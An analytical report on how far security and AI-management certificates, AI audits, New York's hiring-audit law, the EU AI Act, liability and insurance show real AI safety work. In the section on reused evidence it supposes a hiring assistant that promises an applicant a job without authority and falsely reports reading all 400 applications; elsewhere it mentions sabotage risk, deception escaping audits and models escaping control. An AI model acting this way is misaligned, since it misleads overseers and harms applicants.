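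The 80% figure compares certified organisations with others that have the same insurance policy, but the way each firm got its policy may distort the comparison. A firm that got its cover free with a certificate may forget to claim, while one that bought it separately may have done so because it expected to need it.

The certified organisations are also unusual. The Record reports that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations have the certificate. According to Pye Tait Consulting, 31% of large companies have it, but only 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff. However, 35% of the holders surveyed said they first got certified mainly because a government contract required it. Those organisations did not get certified simply because they cared about security, so selection is a somewhat weaker explanation for any difference in performance.

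St James's Place, a British wealth manager, required Cyber Essentials Plus across its network of partner firms. The partners couldn't choose whether to take part, so selection is a smaller problem here than in the insurance data. IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* quotes the company as saying that the fall in incidents "directly correlates" with the scheme's controls. However, IASME runs the scheme, and there was no similar network without the requirement, so it's unclear how incidents would have changed anyway. Still, this case comes closest to a fair test, and it combines named controls, outside testing and a customer that requires both.

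Clark also said that organisations which require the certificate from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. But in the evaluation published the same day, only 8% of the certificate holders surveyed had noticed fewer of these incidents since using the scheme to manage supplier risk, and 57% said it was too difficult to judge.

Pye Tait Consulting did not try to count breaches, because attacks are infrequent and organisations are reluctant to report them. Its survey of certificate holders was not random, since the scheme's own certification bodies passed on most of the invitations. Confidence is also weak evidence of security, because organisations that had never held the certificate felt about as well informed and protected as holders did, which Pye Tait attributes to overconfidence.

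Certificate holders were more worried about attacks, however, at 5.8 out of 10 against 3.7 for the others. In interviews, some said certification had revealed gaps they hadn't known about. Three quarters said they had since gone beyond the five controls, for example by paying for penetration tests or getting ISO 27001. This supports the view that a modest certificate can build capacity for more security work. But holders also thought they would very likely have adopted the five controls without the certificate, in which case some of the further work would probably have happened anyway.

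The evaluation also surveyed 53 organisations that had ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the five controls. The sample is small, so the true share could be from about 30% to 55%, and an ISO 27001 certificate may cover only part of a company. Even at the low end, a buyer can't assume that a vendor with ISO 27001 installs its security updates on time.

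## What does reused evidence leave out in AI, and what are firms doing?

Evidence from a security audit shows who can use or change an AI system, but very little about how the AI behaves. Suppose the firm that sells software for ranking job applicants adds an assistant built on another company's language model. The assistant reads applications, answers applicants' questions by email and books interviews. The table lists six questions a careful buyer might ask about it.

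| Question | Evidence in the SOC 2 and ISO 27001 files | What ISO 42001 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the applications or change the assistant? | Access reviews and login settings | Little |
| What did the assistant do last Tuesday? | Staff logins and changes to settings | Logs of events in the AI system itself |
| Does it send applicants false or offensive messages? | None | A testing method, with criteria the firm chooses |
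| Does it favour younger applicants? | None | An assessment of effects on people, and rules for data quality |
| Does it do things nobody authorised, or misreport what it did? | A list of the systems it can access | Monitoring, and a written statement of intended use |
| Does it behave the same way after an update? | A signed approval of the change | A new risk assessment if the change is significant |

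Security controls help with unauthorised behaviour. If the assistant's account has no permission to send rejections, the assistant can't reject anyone on its own. But it can still misuse the access it has. An assistant with permission to email applicants could promise one of them a job without failing any access check. It could also tell a recruiter that it had read all 400 applications when it had read 50. The login records would show that its account opened the database, but not that its summary was false.

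### What an ISO 42001 auditor sees

ISO 42001 covers the behavioural questions mostly through procedures and records. For age bias, the auditor would see the impact assessment, the test plan, the results and a note of what the firm did about them. A diligent auditor would also ask for the raw results and have a tester explain them. But the auditor normally doesn't test the assistant on a fresh set of applications. If the firm's own test was too easy, the auditor has to spot that from the paperwork.

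Updates are a particular problem because the supplier could replace the language model without telling this firm, which can't reassess a change it doesn't know about. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that this has happened to outside evaluators, when providers swapped in weaker models because the providers' systems were overloaded.

### Why test results wear out

A security setting is either on or off, so one look at it is good evidence until someone changes it. An AI model's behaviour varies from one conversation to the next, and rare failures take a lot of testing to find. If the assistant sends a harmful message once in every 1,000 conversations, the chance of seeing at least one in a test of n conversations is

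chance = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

If an AI system sends a harmful message in about one of every 1,000 conversations, a test of 60 conversations has a 6% chance of catching the problem, and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95%. A firm that runs 50,000 conversations a year would send about 50 harmful messages. After an update, the firm has to run the test again because the old result applies to a different system.

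Software can run and score much of this testing, so repeating it may become much cheaper. But reusing the same questions can make the results less reliable. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, warn about leakage, in which a developer knows the test in advance. Their example is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark for which OpenAI had undisclosed access to the questions and many of the answers. Even without training a model on the answers, a developer can distort its score by releasing whichever version does best on the known test. An AI test therefore loses value each time the developer sees it, unlike an access review, which a firm can safely show to three auditors.

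Standards that specify tests also go out of date. Manheim and colleagues point out that within a year ChatGPT moved to a new model and gained the ability to handle images, so an audit standard written for its first version would soon have missed much of the product. In early 2023, programmers also began linking copies of text-only models to carry out multi-step plans, which earlier audits had not tested for. ISO 42001 largely avoids this problem because it leaves the tests to the firm.

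### What deeper audits cost

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of audit for companies that develop the most capable AI models. At higher levels, auditors have more access and rely less on what the company tells them.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor does | What the audit can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions and some internal information | Runs private tests and interviews key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
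| 2 | Months; internal documents, past incidents and some view of how the model works | Repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one in use | Problems outside the sample; hidden projects; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years; full access to models and relevant decisions | Follows training and releases as they happen | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
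| 4 | Continuous; records that show tampering, and surprise inspections | Uses several independent teams and tests the monitoring equipment itself | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain. It recommends level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and describes levels 3 and 4 as infeasible for now. Level 1 was the best existing practice in January 2026. One of the few examples was a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage work. Even level 1 costs at least 15 times the top of Vanta's price range for a first ISO 42001 audit, though the work is very different.

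Reusing security evidence would save little in the proposed audits, because information security is only one of the four types of risk they cover. The others are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, and harms that arise from how people relate to AI, such as emotional dependence. If security work made up a quarter of the cost of a $1 million audit and existing evidence halved that part, the saving would be $125,000, or 12.5%. The paper finds that leading AI companies' own safety policies cover information security fully and the other three risks only partly.

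An auditor who reuses the company's file also gives up part of what the client is paying for. At level 2, the auditor must rely on direct evidence instead of the company's account, so someone has to repeat tests the company has already run. Costs could fall as auditors automate their work and spread the expense of secure testing facilities over more audits. But as the risk of missing a problem grows, auditors may need to spend more on computing, which could cancel the saving.

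Audit costs can be shared more widely along the supply chain. If the developer of a language model pays $1 million for an audit and has 10,000 business customers, the audit costs $100 per customer. One of those customers, the firm that sells the hiring assistant, could never afford such an audit alone. It still has to test its own product, because it has added instructions, data and permissions that the developer's auditor never saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls it an "abstraction error" to treat a test of one part as a verdict on the whole.

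### Confidence and actual controls

Schellman's *New Report* (2026) suggests that many American companies overestimate their readiness for an AI audit. In April and May 2026, Schellman surveyed 525 people who work on AI governance at companies with at least 500 employees and $100 million in revenue, and 74% thought their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit.

| What respondents reported | Share |
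|---|---|
| Money set aside for AI governance | 90% |
| Could pass an AI compliance audit today | 74% |
| A formal AI governance policy | 57% |
| Procedures for AI incidents | 44% |
| A fully mature governance programme | 27% |

Schellman, which sells audits, treats only the 27% as really ready in its headline. This overstates the gap, because a company can pass an audit without a fully mature programme. The middle rows are more informative. Even if the companies without a formal AI policy overlap as little as possible with the confident ones, at least 17% of all respondents must expect to pass despite having no such policy. ISO 42001 requires one, so they would probably fail that audit. At least 30% must be confident despite having no procedures for AI incidents.

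The accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton surveyed nearly 1,000 senior leaders in early 2026, according to Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm*. Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* reports that 78% of executives lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days. This seems to contradict Schellman's survey, but the wording probably explains much of the difference. An executive who thinks the company would pass, but isn't sure, counts as ready in Schellman's survey and as lacking strong confidence in Grant Thornton's.

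Schellman also found that 78% of organisations with mature AI governance had AI agents in live use, compared with 22% of those still developing their governance. Good governance may let companies deploy agents safely, or companies that use more agents may need more governance. Respondents also credited governance with greater efficiency, readiness for regulation, easier growth in AI use and more customer trust, none of which measures harm.

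Companies' AI governance looks weaker in their public documents than in surveys. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) examined what 2,972 mostly large companies disclose about AI. Of these, 43.7% had an AI strategy and 40% had oversight by the board or a committee. Only 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems, and 2.7% reported a model registry, a formal record of the models a company uses. About 72% reported no impact assessment of any kind.

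Researchers counted only what companies stated explicitly, so these figures understate what companies do. Companies have much more reason to advertise their strategy than to publish a list of their models. Still, the missing items are the ones a safety team would need first, and a company can't test models it doesn't know it runs.

The same data show companies stretching security and privacy work to cover AI. Among the 31% of companies with staff or resources for AI governance, the most common choice was the data protection officer, who already handles privacy law. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO conclude that many organisations are building AI governance on existing security and data protection roles. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because only 11% of the companies with such resources, or about 100, named that officer. The pattern in impact assessments is clearer, since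 data protection assessments (18%) were more than twice as common as human rights assessments (7%).

About 13% of the companies named a governance framework they follow, although one graphic in the report gives 28.7%. Of those that named one, 53% cited the EU AI Act and only 10% cited ISO's AI standards. Using the 13% figure, about 40 companies cited the ISO standards, and citing a standard doesn't mean a company is certified.

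### The White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Nobody set up a way to check them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored 13%.

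| What the company had to show | Companies that did, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
| It belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| The forum shares information about risks | 7 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Its adversarial tests cover all the risks in the commitment | 2 |
| Its trust and safety team has the resources or authority to act | 2 |

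Companies did best where compliance was easy or helped sales. Every company described its models' abilities, which also helps advertise them. All 16 got credit for the forum because they had joined a government-run consortium, but far fewer could show that they had used such a forum to share information about risks. The last row is the closest to a measure of safety investment, and only Google and Inflection qualified, which leaves out the top scorer, OpenAI.

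These scores measure disclosure, so a company that did the work but didn't disclose it could score poorly. The companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments. Some questions left room for judgement, and the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the answers. Wang and colleagues don't estimate what the companies would have done without the commitments.

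The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Ordinary security evidence should cover this topic well, since it concerns access, insiders and theft. Some of the 11 develop few models of their own, and others may withhold details to avoid helping attackers. A customer who signs a confidentiality agreement may see a SOC 2 report, but even good security evidence can't reassure the public if the public never sees it.

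### Certificates at leading AI companies

Some of the best-known AI companies hold ISO 42001 certificates. Anthropic announced one for its AI management system in January 2025, and Microsoft has one covering Microsoft 365 Copilot. AWS's first certificate covered Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Bedrock gives customers access to models from several developers. Its certificate concerns how AWS runs the service, so a buyer who wants to know how another company trained and tested one of those models has to ask that company.

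Schellman's published results, the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO data, and the White House scores don't show whether certified companies spend more on safety or have fewer accidents. A researcher could compare certificate dates with incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. This would be a crude test, because journalists write more about large companies, which are also more likely to be certified. Spending would be even harder to compare, because companies rarely publish what they spend on safety and may count compliance staff in the total.

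### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an audit of AI behaviour. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to get a bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum.

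The law covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age, so the firm could comply fully without testing whether its hiring assistant favours younger applicants.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) looked for evidence that employers were following the law and found only 13 distinct audit reports. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) found 44 reports containing 116 audits after a search of more than a year. It found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although an industry report says more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

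The gap doesn't prove that employers are breaking the law, because the law doesn't cover every tool and employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether it covers theirs. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell a company that ignores the law from one that the law doesn't cover.

The published audits also reuse evidence in ways that make them less informative. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in audits posted by different employers, almost all of them for tools from one vendor, HireVue. Pooling is cheaper, and it can help small employers with too few applicants for a reliable calculation. But employers use the same scores differently, and this can change the audit's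 result.

Suppose two groups of applicants are the same size and have scores that follow bell curves with the same spread, but one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. For tools that score applicants, the law compares the share of each group above the median score. Here those shares are 46% and 54%, a ratio of 0.85, which looks acceptable. But an employer that interviews only the top 5% would interview about 4% of the lower-scoring group and 6% of the other, a ratio of 0.66, which an accurate audit would not show.

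Missing data is a larger weakness, since 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. If x applicants are unknown, a group's true selection rate lies between

selected / (applied + x) and (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Suppose 22 of 50 Black applicants advance and the most selected group has a rate of 50%. The reported ratio is 0.88. If there are also 20 applicants of unknown race, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.63, if all 20 are Black and none advance, to 1.2, if all 20 are Black and all advance. Under the worst-case assumption, 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants resemble the known ones, 28% could be. The researchers accept that the worst case is unlikely, but employers publish the single figure without the range.

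Some audits used invented applicants, as the law allows, because there was too little real data. At least one generated its scores at random, so its results had nothing to do with the tool. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants.

The law has still produced some useful information. More than half of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, so auditors didn't hide every bad result, and researchers now have a public dataset on tools that outsiders couldn't examine before. The city could also enforce the law better. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025 and criticised how the city handled complaints and checked employers' compliance.

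### Avoision under the EU AI Act

An employer that decides its software falls outside New York's law may be right, or it may have set things up so that it can make that claim. The second case is avoision, which means legally sidestepping a law's purpose. Yew and colleagues describe three ways a firm might do this under the EU AI Act, each with a precedent from another field. The last column of the table applies their idea to the hiring assistant.

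| Method | Earlier example | Possible version for the hiring assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Stay outside the law's scope | When the EU regulated genetically modified crops, seed producers altered plants with radiation and chemicals instead | Have a recruiter approve every ranking and argue that the software isn't autonomous |
| Claim an exemption | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for research | Describe live trials with employers as scientific research |
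| Move to a category with lighter rules | Chrysler imported vehicles as passenger cars for a tax break, then removed seats so that lighter environmental rules for trucks applied | Describe the software as a filing tool that doesn't evaluate applicants |

The first argument looks weak for this product, because the Act's definition of an AI system includes software that produces recommendations. It may be stronger where a person does more of the job.

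A regulator or customer could check whether the human review is real by asking for ordinary logs of how long the recruiter spent on each ranking and how often the recruiter changed one. A recruiter who approves 400 rankings in ten minutes without changing any isn't reviewing them.

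## Which rules and contracts tie certificates to real safety work?

Logs of how long a recruiter spends on each ranking are cheap to keep, but they change nothing unless someone has both the right and a reason to read them. An ISO 42001 auditor has the right but a weaker reason, because the firm being audited pays the auditor and can hire another one next time. Economists working with a regulator in India once removed this conflict of interest and measured the effect.

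### Auditors the client doesn't choose

In 1996, Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for its most polluting plants. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution in its waste water and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the state regulator. The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their licence every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. No audit firm could keep a client for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence.

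Nobody trusted the audit reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that a plant could buy an audit for as little as $200–300. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently weren't taking the measurements.

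The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions to new rules for 2009 and 2010.

| Change | Temptation it removed |
|---|---|
| The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random | Shopping for a lenient auditor |
| Auditors got a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool | Pleasing the client, or skipping work the fee didn't cover |
| Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks | Inventing numbers |
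| From the second year, auditors got 35,000, 40,000 or 52,500 rupees depending on their accuracy | Doing only enough to look plausible |

The repeat readings also showed how inaccurate the old audits were. For dust in boiler smoke, auditors under the old rules reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. Almost three quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, which made plants look compliant but not suspiciously clean. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

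The new rules cut those false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The improvement was incomplete, since auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of their dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

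About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread). For organic waste in water that received no further treatment, that would be a reduction of about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. Water pollution was lower, but there was no clear change in air pollution. The effect was partly due to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

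Nearly all of the improvement happened at the worst plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This happened because truthful audits reduced pollution where they could get a plant shut down, and the regulator rarely threatened that for small violations. Plants at more than ten times the limit faced a closure warning or a power cut in over 70% of cases, while those less than 1.5 times over it faced one in under 10%.

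Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They tested the four changes as a package, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay itself had an effect. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

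### Could the same design work for AI?

Repeat checks are effective because each auditor has many clients. If an auditor invents results for 15 plants, and each plant has a 20% chance of a second visit, there is a 96% chance that at least one will be revisited. If a certifier passes 100 AI clients without looking, and each has only a 2% chance of being rechecked by a second team, the chance of at least one recheck is still 87%. If an audit and a recheck each cost $7,000, this raises the price per client by $140.

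The second team has to repeat the measurement, though. This is easy for a login check, but repeating an age-bias test on hiring software requires a set of applications the firm hasn't seen and the same version of the model, so the firm would have to keep old versions available. A team that only rereads the first auditor's file would catch copied text, as the accountants' peer reviewers now try to do, but it wouldn't discover that a test was never run.

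Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant, whereas ISO 42001 lets each firm set its own criteria. A recheck could therefore establish whether the gap between older and younger applicants is as small as the firm reported, but not whether it's small enough. Certifiers that score poorly would also need to face a penalty, such as losing accreditation. A flat fee without rechecks could make matters worse, because an auditor who no longer has to please the client would have little reason to work hard.

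Someone also has to assign auditors to firms. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited firm hired its auditor directly. The EU has since moved partly away from that model. Its AI Office is now responsible for assessing some of the high-risk AI systems that need an outside assessment, and the European Commission assigns the work to an approved body, which it can replace for poor performance. The provider still pays that body directly, and the rule, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), doesn't include random assignment or rechecks. The rule also covers few firms, mainly those that build a system on their own general-purpose model or into a very large online platform.

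*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes milder remedies for the leading AI companies, including standard contract terms that prevent them from shopping for a friendly auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that inspects auditors under Sarbanes–Oxley.

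### Presumption of conformity in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, firms benefit from following harmonised standards, whether or not they hold a certificate. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission then lists them in the EU's Official Journal. If a firm follows one, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, though they can still prove otherwise.

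The first such standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, which covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. It is part of a wider set still in development, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, written at the draft stage, explained that the standard was meant to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which requires procedures for testing, data management, monitoring after sale and reporting incidents.

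A firm certified to ISO 42001 will already have many of the procedures EN 18286 requires, but its certificate gives it no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. EN 18286 is therefore likely to become one more standard in the bundle and to require some work of its own.

For the firm that sells hiring software, the effect is limited in two ways. First, hiring is a high-risk use under the Act, but providers of hiring software assess themselves, so the firm can follow EN 18286 and declare its own conformity without an outside auditor. Second, the presumption covers only the quality management system. Other articles require the firm to examine its data for bias and to test the software before sale against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. The firm chooses the thresholds, as it does under ISO 42001, but under the Act it can't legally skip the test. Breaking these rules can bring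 fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

There is no evidence yet on whether the presumption changes what firms do, because the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027. It could become a paperwork exercise if the remaining standards cover procedures but not results, and companies have a say in what the standards cover. Burnat and Davidson cite research arguing that the Act routes the regulator's burden of proof through standards bodies that vendors influence. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman expresses concern about how openly those bodies work.

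### Reusing evidence under the AI Act

The Act always allowed some reuse, and the 2026 amendments, in force since 27 July, allow more.

| Situation | What the firm can reuse | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on product security | Compliance with that law's requirements counts for the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement | Covers cybersecurity only |
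| The AI is part of a product such as a medical device | One assessment covers both the product law and the AI Act | Must include the AI requirements and the quality system |
| A product law already protects people as well or better | The Commission can switch off the overlapping AI Act duty | Overall protection must not fall |
| A deployer must assess the effect on fundamental rights | Relevant parts of its data protection assessment | Only where these already meet the duty |
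| The firm is small | A short documentation form, and simpler versions of some parts of the quality system | Same level of protection |

The cybersecurity rule is a form of reciprocity in which one finding counts under two laws. This seems safe because both laws cover the same thing. The rule on fundamental rights is easier to abuse. A data protection assessment may cover why an organisation holds people's records and how it secures them, but not which people its software ranks last. Data protection assessments are already much more common than fundamental rights assessments, so many organisations will start from one and some will do nothing more.

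One amendment makes the safety work itself cheaper, which in the formal model was worth more than cheaper proof. Firms checking an AI system for bias may now, under strict conditions, use sensitive data such as ethnicity when other data won't do. A lack of such data undermined many of New York's hiring audits. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment doesn't require anyone to check for bias. Another article requires this of providers of high-risk systems, but others can ignore the new permission.

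The amendments also moved the main deadlines, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and the start of enforcement by the Commission and national authorities (EUbusiness) |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education |
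| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Hiring software on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch early and to avoid large redesigns afterwards. If regulators treated retraining the software to remove an age bias as a significant change, fixing the bias would make all the high-risk rules apply. Guidance could prevent that perverse result.

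### Legal shields in American states

Some American states offer firms a defence in court if they follow a recognised framework. Ohio did this for data breaches in 2018, for companies whose security programme follows NIST guidance or the ISO 27000 standards. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has applied the idea to AI since January 2026. It gives firms a defence if they discover their own violation through feedback or testing, or through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's framework for generative AI or a similar recognised one. ISO 42001 could plausibly qualify as similar.

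This is better drafted than a plain exemption for certificate holders, because the firm has to find the problem as well as follow the framework. But the Texas law mainly bans intentional misconduct, and a difference in outcomes between groups doesn't by itself prove intent. A vendor whose software accidentally ranks older applicants too low probably hasn't broken the law, so it needs no defence and gains little from following the framework.

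Colorado's 2024 AI law went further by imposing a duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems. It gave a defence to firms that found and fixed a violation and also followed NIST's framework, ISO 42001 or an equivalent. No court ever applied the law. The legislature postponed it and then, in 2026, replaced it with a narrower one based mainly on notices, records and human review.

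A small calculation shows why the second condition matters. Suppose a vendor expects to pay 100 in fines and damages if it doesn't test for bias and 40 if it does, so it will test whenever testing costs less than 60. A law then halves what certificate holders pay in fines and damages.

| Rule | The vendor tests if testing costs less than |
|---|---|
| No shield | 60 |
| Shield for anyone with a certificate costing 15 | 30 |
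| Shield only for firms that have the certificate and test | 65 |
| The same, with a certificate costing 5 | 75 |

In the second row, the careless vendor gains more from the shield than the careful one because it faced higher expected penalties. It pays 15 for the certificate and saves 50, without having to test. If the certificate cost more than 50, no vendor would buy it for the shield, and the threshold would stay at 60. So a loose shield does harm only when certificates are cheap, and bundling makes them cheap. With a strict shield, cheaper certificates help because they increase the reward for vendors that test. The halving and the prices are invented, but the order of the rows would be the same for any shield that reduces penalties by a fixed share, as long as the certificate is also worth buying for careful vendors.

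### Reporting incidents

A duty to report incidents gives the regulator evidence that doesn't come through an auditor. It also makes a certificate easier to judge, because anyone can then ask how many certified firms had an incident. AI has lacked a measure like the one restatements provide in accounting.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for the most widespread incidents | From December 2027 for uses such as hiring |
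| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

The two state laws concern catastrophic risks, such as a stolen model or one that escapes its developer's control, so the hiring firm has nothing to report under either. The EU's wider definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which could cover discrimination against older applicants. Under the 2026 amendments, providers that the AI Office supervises report to it directly, and it can enter their offices, examine their records and order access to their systems.

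Evidence from data breaches suggests that disclosure helps modestly. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in 2011 that American laws requiring firms to notify people of data breaches had reduced identity theft by about 6%. However, breaches usually come to light when stolen data appear for sale. An age bias in an AI system doesn't surface that way, and a vendor that never tests for it will truthfully have nothing to report. Reporting duties therefore work best alongside a duty to test, which the AI Act includes for high-risk systems.

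Certificates can turn into paperwork when firms file reports that nobody reads. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that a serious incident or major release trigger a new review, and that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. A certifier could write both rules into its contract with the client. A certificate is worth less to the next buyer if it stays valid after an incident without a new review.

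### Liability and insurance

Liability law makes a firm pay for harm regardless of its certificates. A new EU product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. If a company refuses to hand over evidence that a court has ordered, the court can presume that the product was defective, so having no test records is no longer a safe strategy. But the directive compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it doesn't cover someone whose application an AI system rejects.

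American discrimination law is closer to the hiring case. In 2025 a federal judge in California let a suit against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, proceed as a collective action for people aged 40 and over. The court has not found that the software discriminates. Still, a vendor aware of the case has to count older applicants' losses among its own risks.

Insurers turn liability into a yearly premium. If a vendor expects to pay 100 in liability without testing and 40 with it, an insurer that can tell whether vendors test would charge about 60 more to those that don't, which gives them a good reason to test. If the insurer sees only a certificate that vendors can get with or without testing, it has to charge them all the same, say 70, and testing doesn't lower the premium. Insurance could then weaken the incentive to test that liability had created, because the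 insurer pays for the accidents.

The AI Underwriting Company, an American start-up, tries to avoid this with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that it links to insurance cover. Certification includes an audit of controls and technical tests of the agent, which are repeated during the year. Testers would try to make the hiring assistant leak applications or promise jobs, for example. This is closer to real safety work than most of what ISO 42001 auditors examine, and an insurer that pays claims has a reason to keep the tests hard. That reason weakens if the company that sells the certificate passes the losses to another insurer.

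No insurer is known to have published claims data comparing certified AI agents with uncertified ones. The nearest evidence is the British insurance data on Cyber Essentials holders, but they also reflect who chooses to get certified. A fair comparison would need firms that bought the same cover at the same price, some with the certificate and some without.

Many insurers would prefer not to cover AI and have asked regulators to let them exclude it. *Frontier AI Auditing*, two of whose contributors work at the AI Underwriting Company, recommends that governments decide on those requests quickly and require AI companies that sell to the state to hold insurance that explicitly covers AI. An insurer that excludes AI losses has no reason to ask how the AI was tested. Even one that covers them will care mainly about harms that lead to claims, which excludes the harms to most rejected applicants.

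### What buyers can put in a contract

Buyers can ask vendors for more without a new law, and cheaper proof makes it easier for vendors to meet higher minimum purchasing requirements. The terms below also reveal more of the system than another bundled certificate would, at least when somebody enforces them.

| Contract term | What the vendor has to do | How it becomes paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Scope statement naming the product sold | Include that product in the certificate | The buyer files it unread |
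| Test results, with the number of cases and failures | Run the test | The vendor picks an easy one |
| A trial on data the buyer supplies | Pass a test it hasn't seen | The buyer uses the vendor's sample data |
| Notice before the model changes | Track its own supplier's updates | Notices pile up in an inbox |
| Right to audit | Keep records that can survive a visit | No buyer ever visits |
| Payment if failures exceed an agreed rate | Reduce failures | The two sides argue over what counts |

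The number of test cases matters because rare failures take many cases to find. If a vendor reports no harmful messages in n test conversations, the buyer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, so a clean result on 300 conversations is compatible with a failure rate of about 1 in 100.

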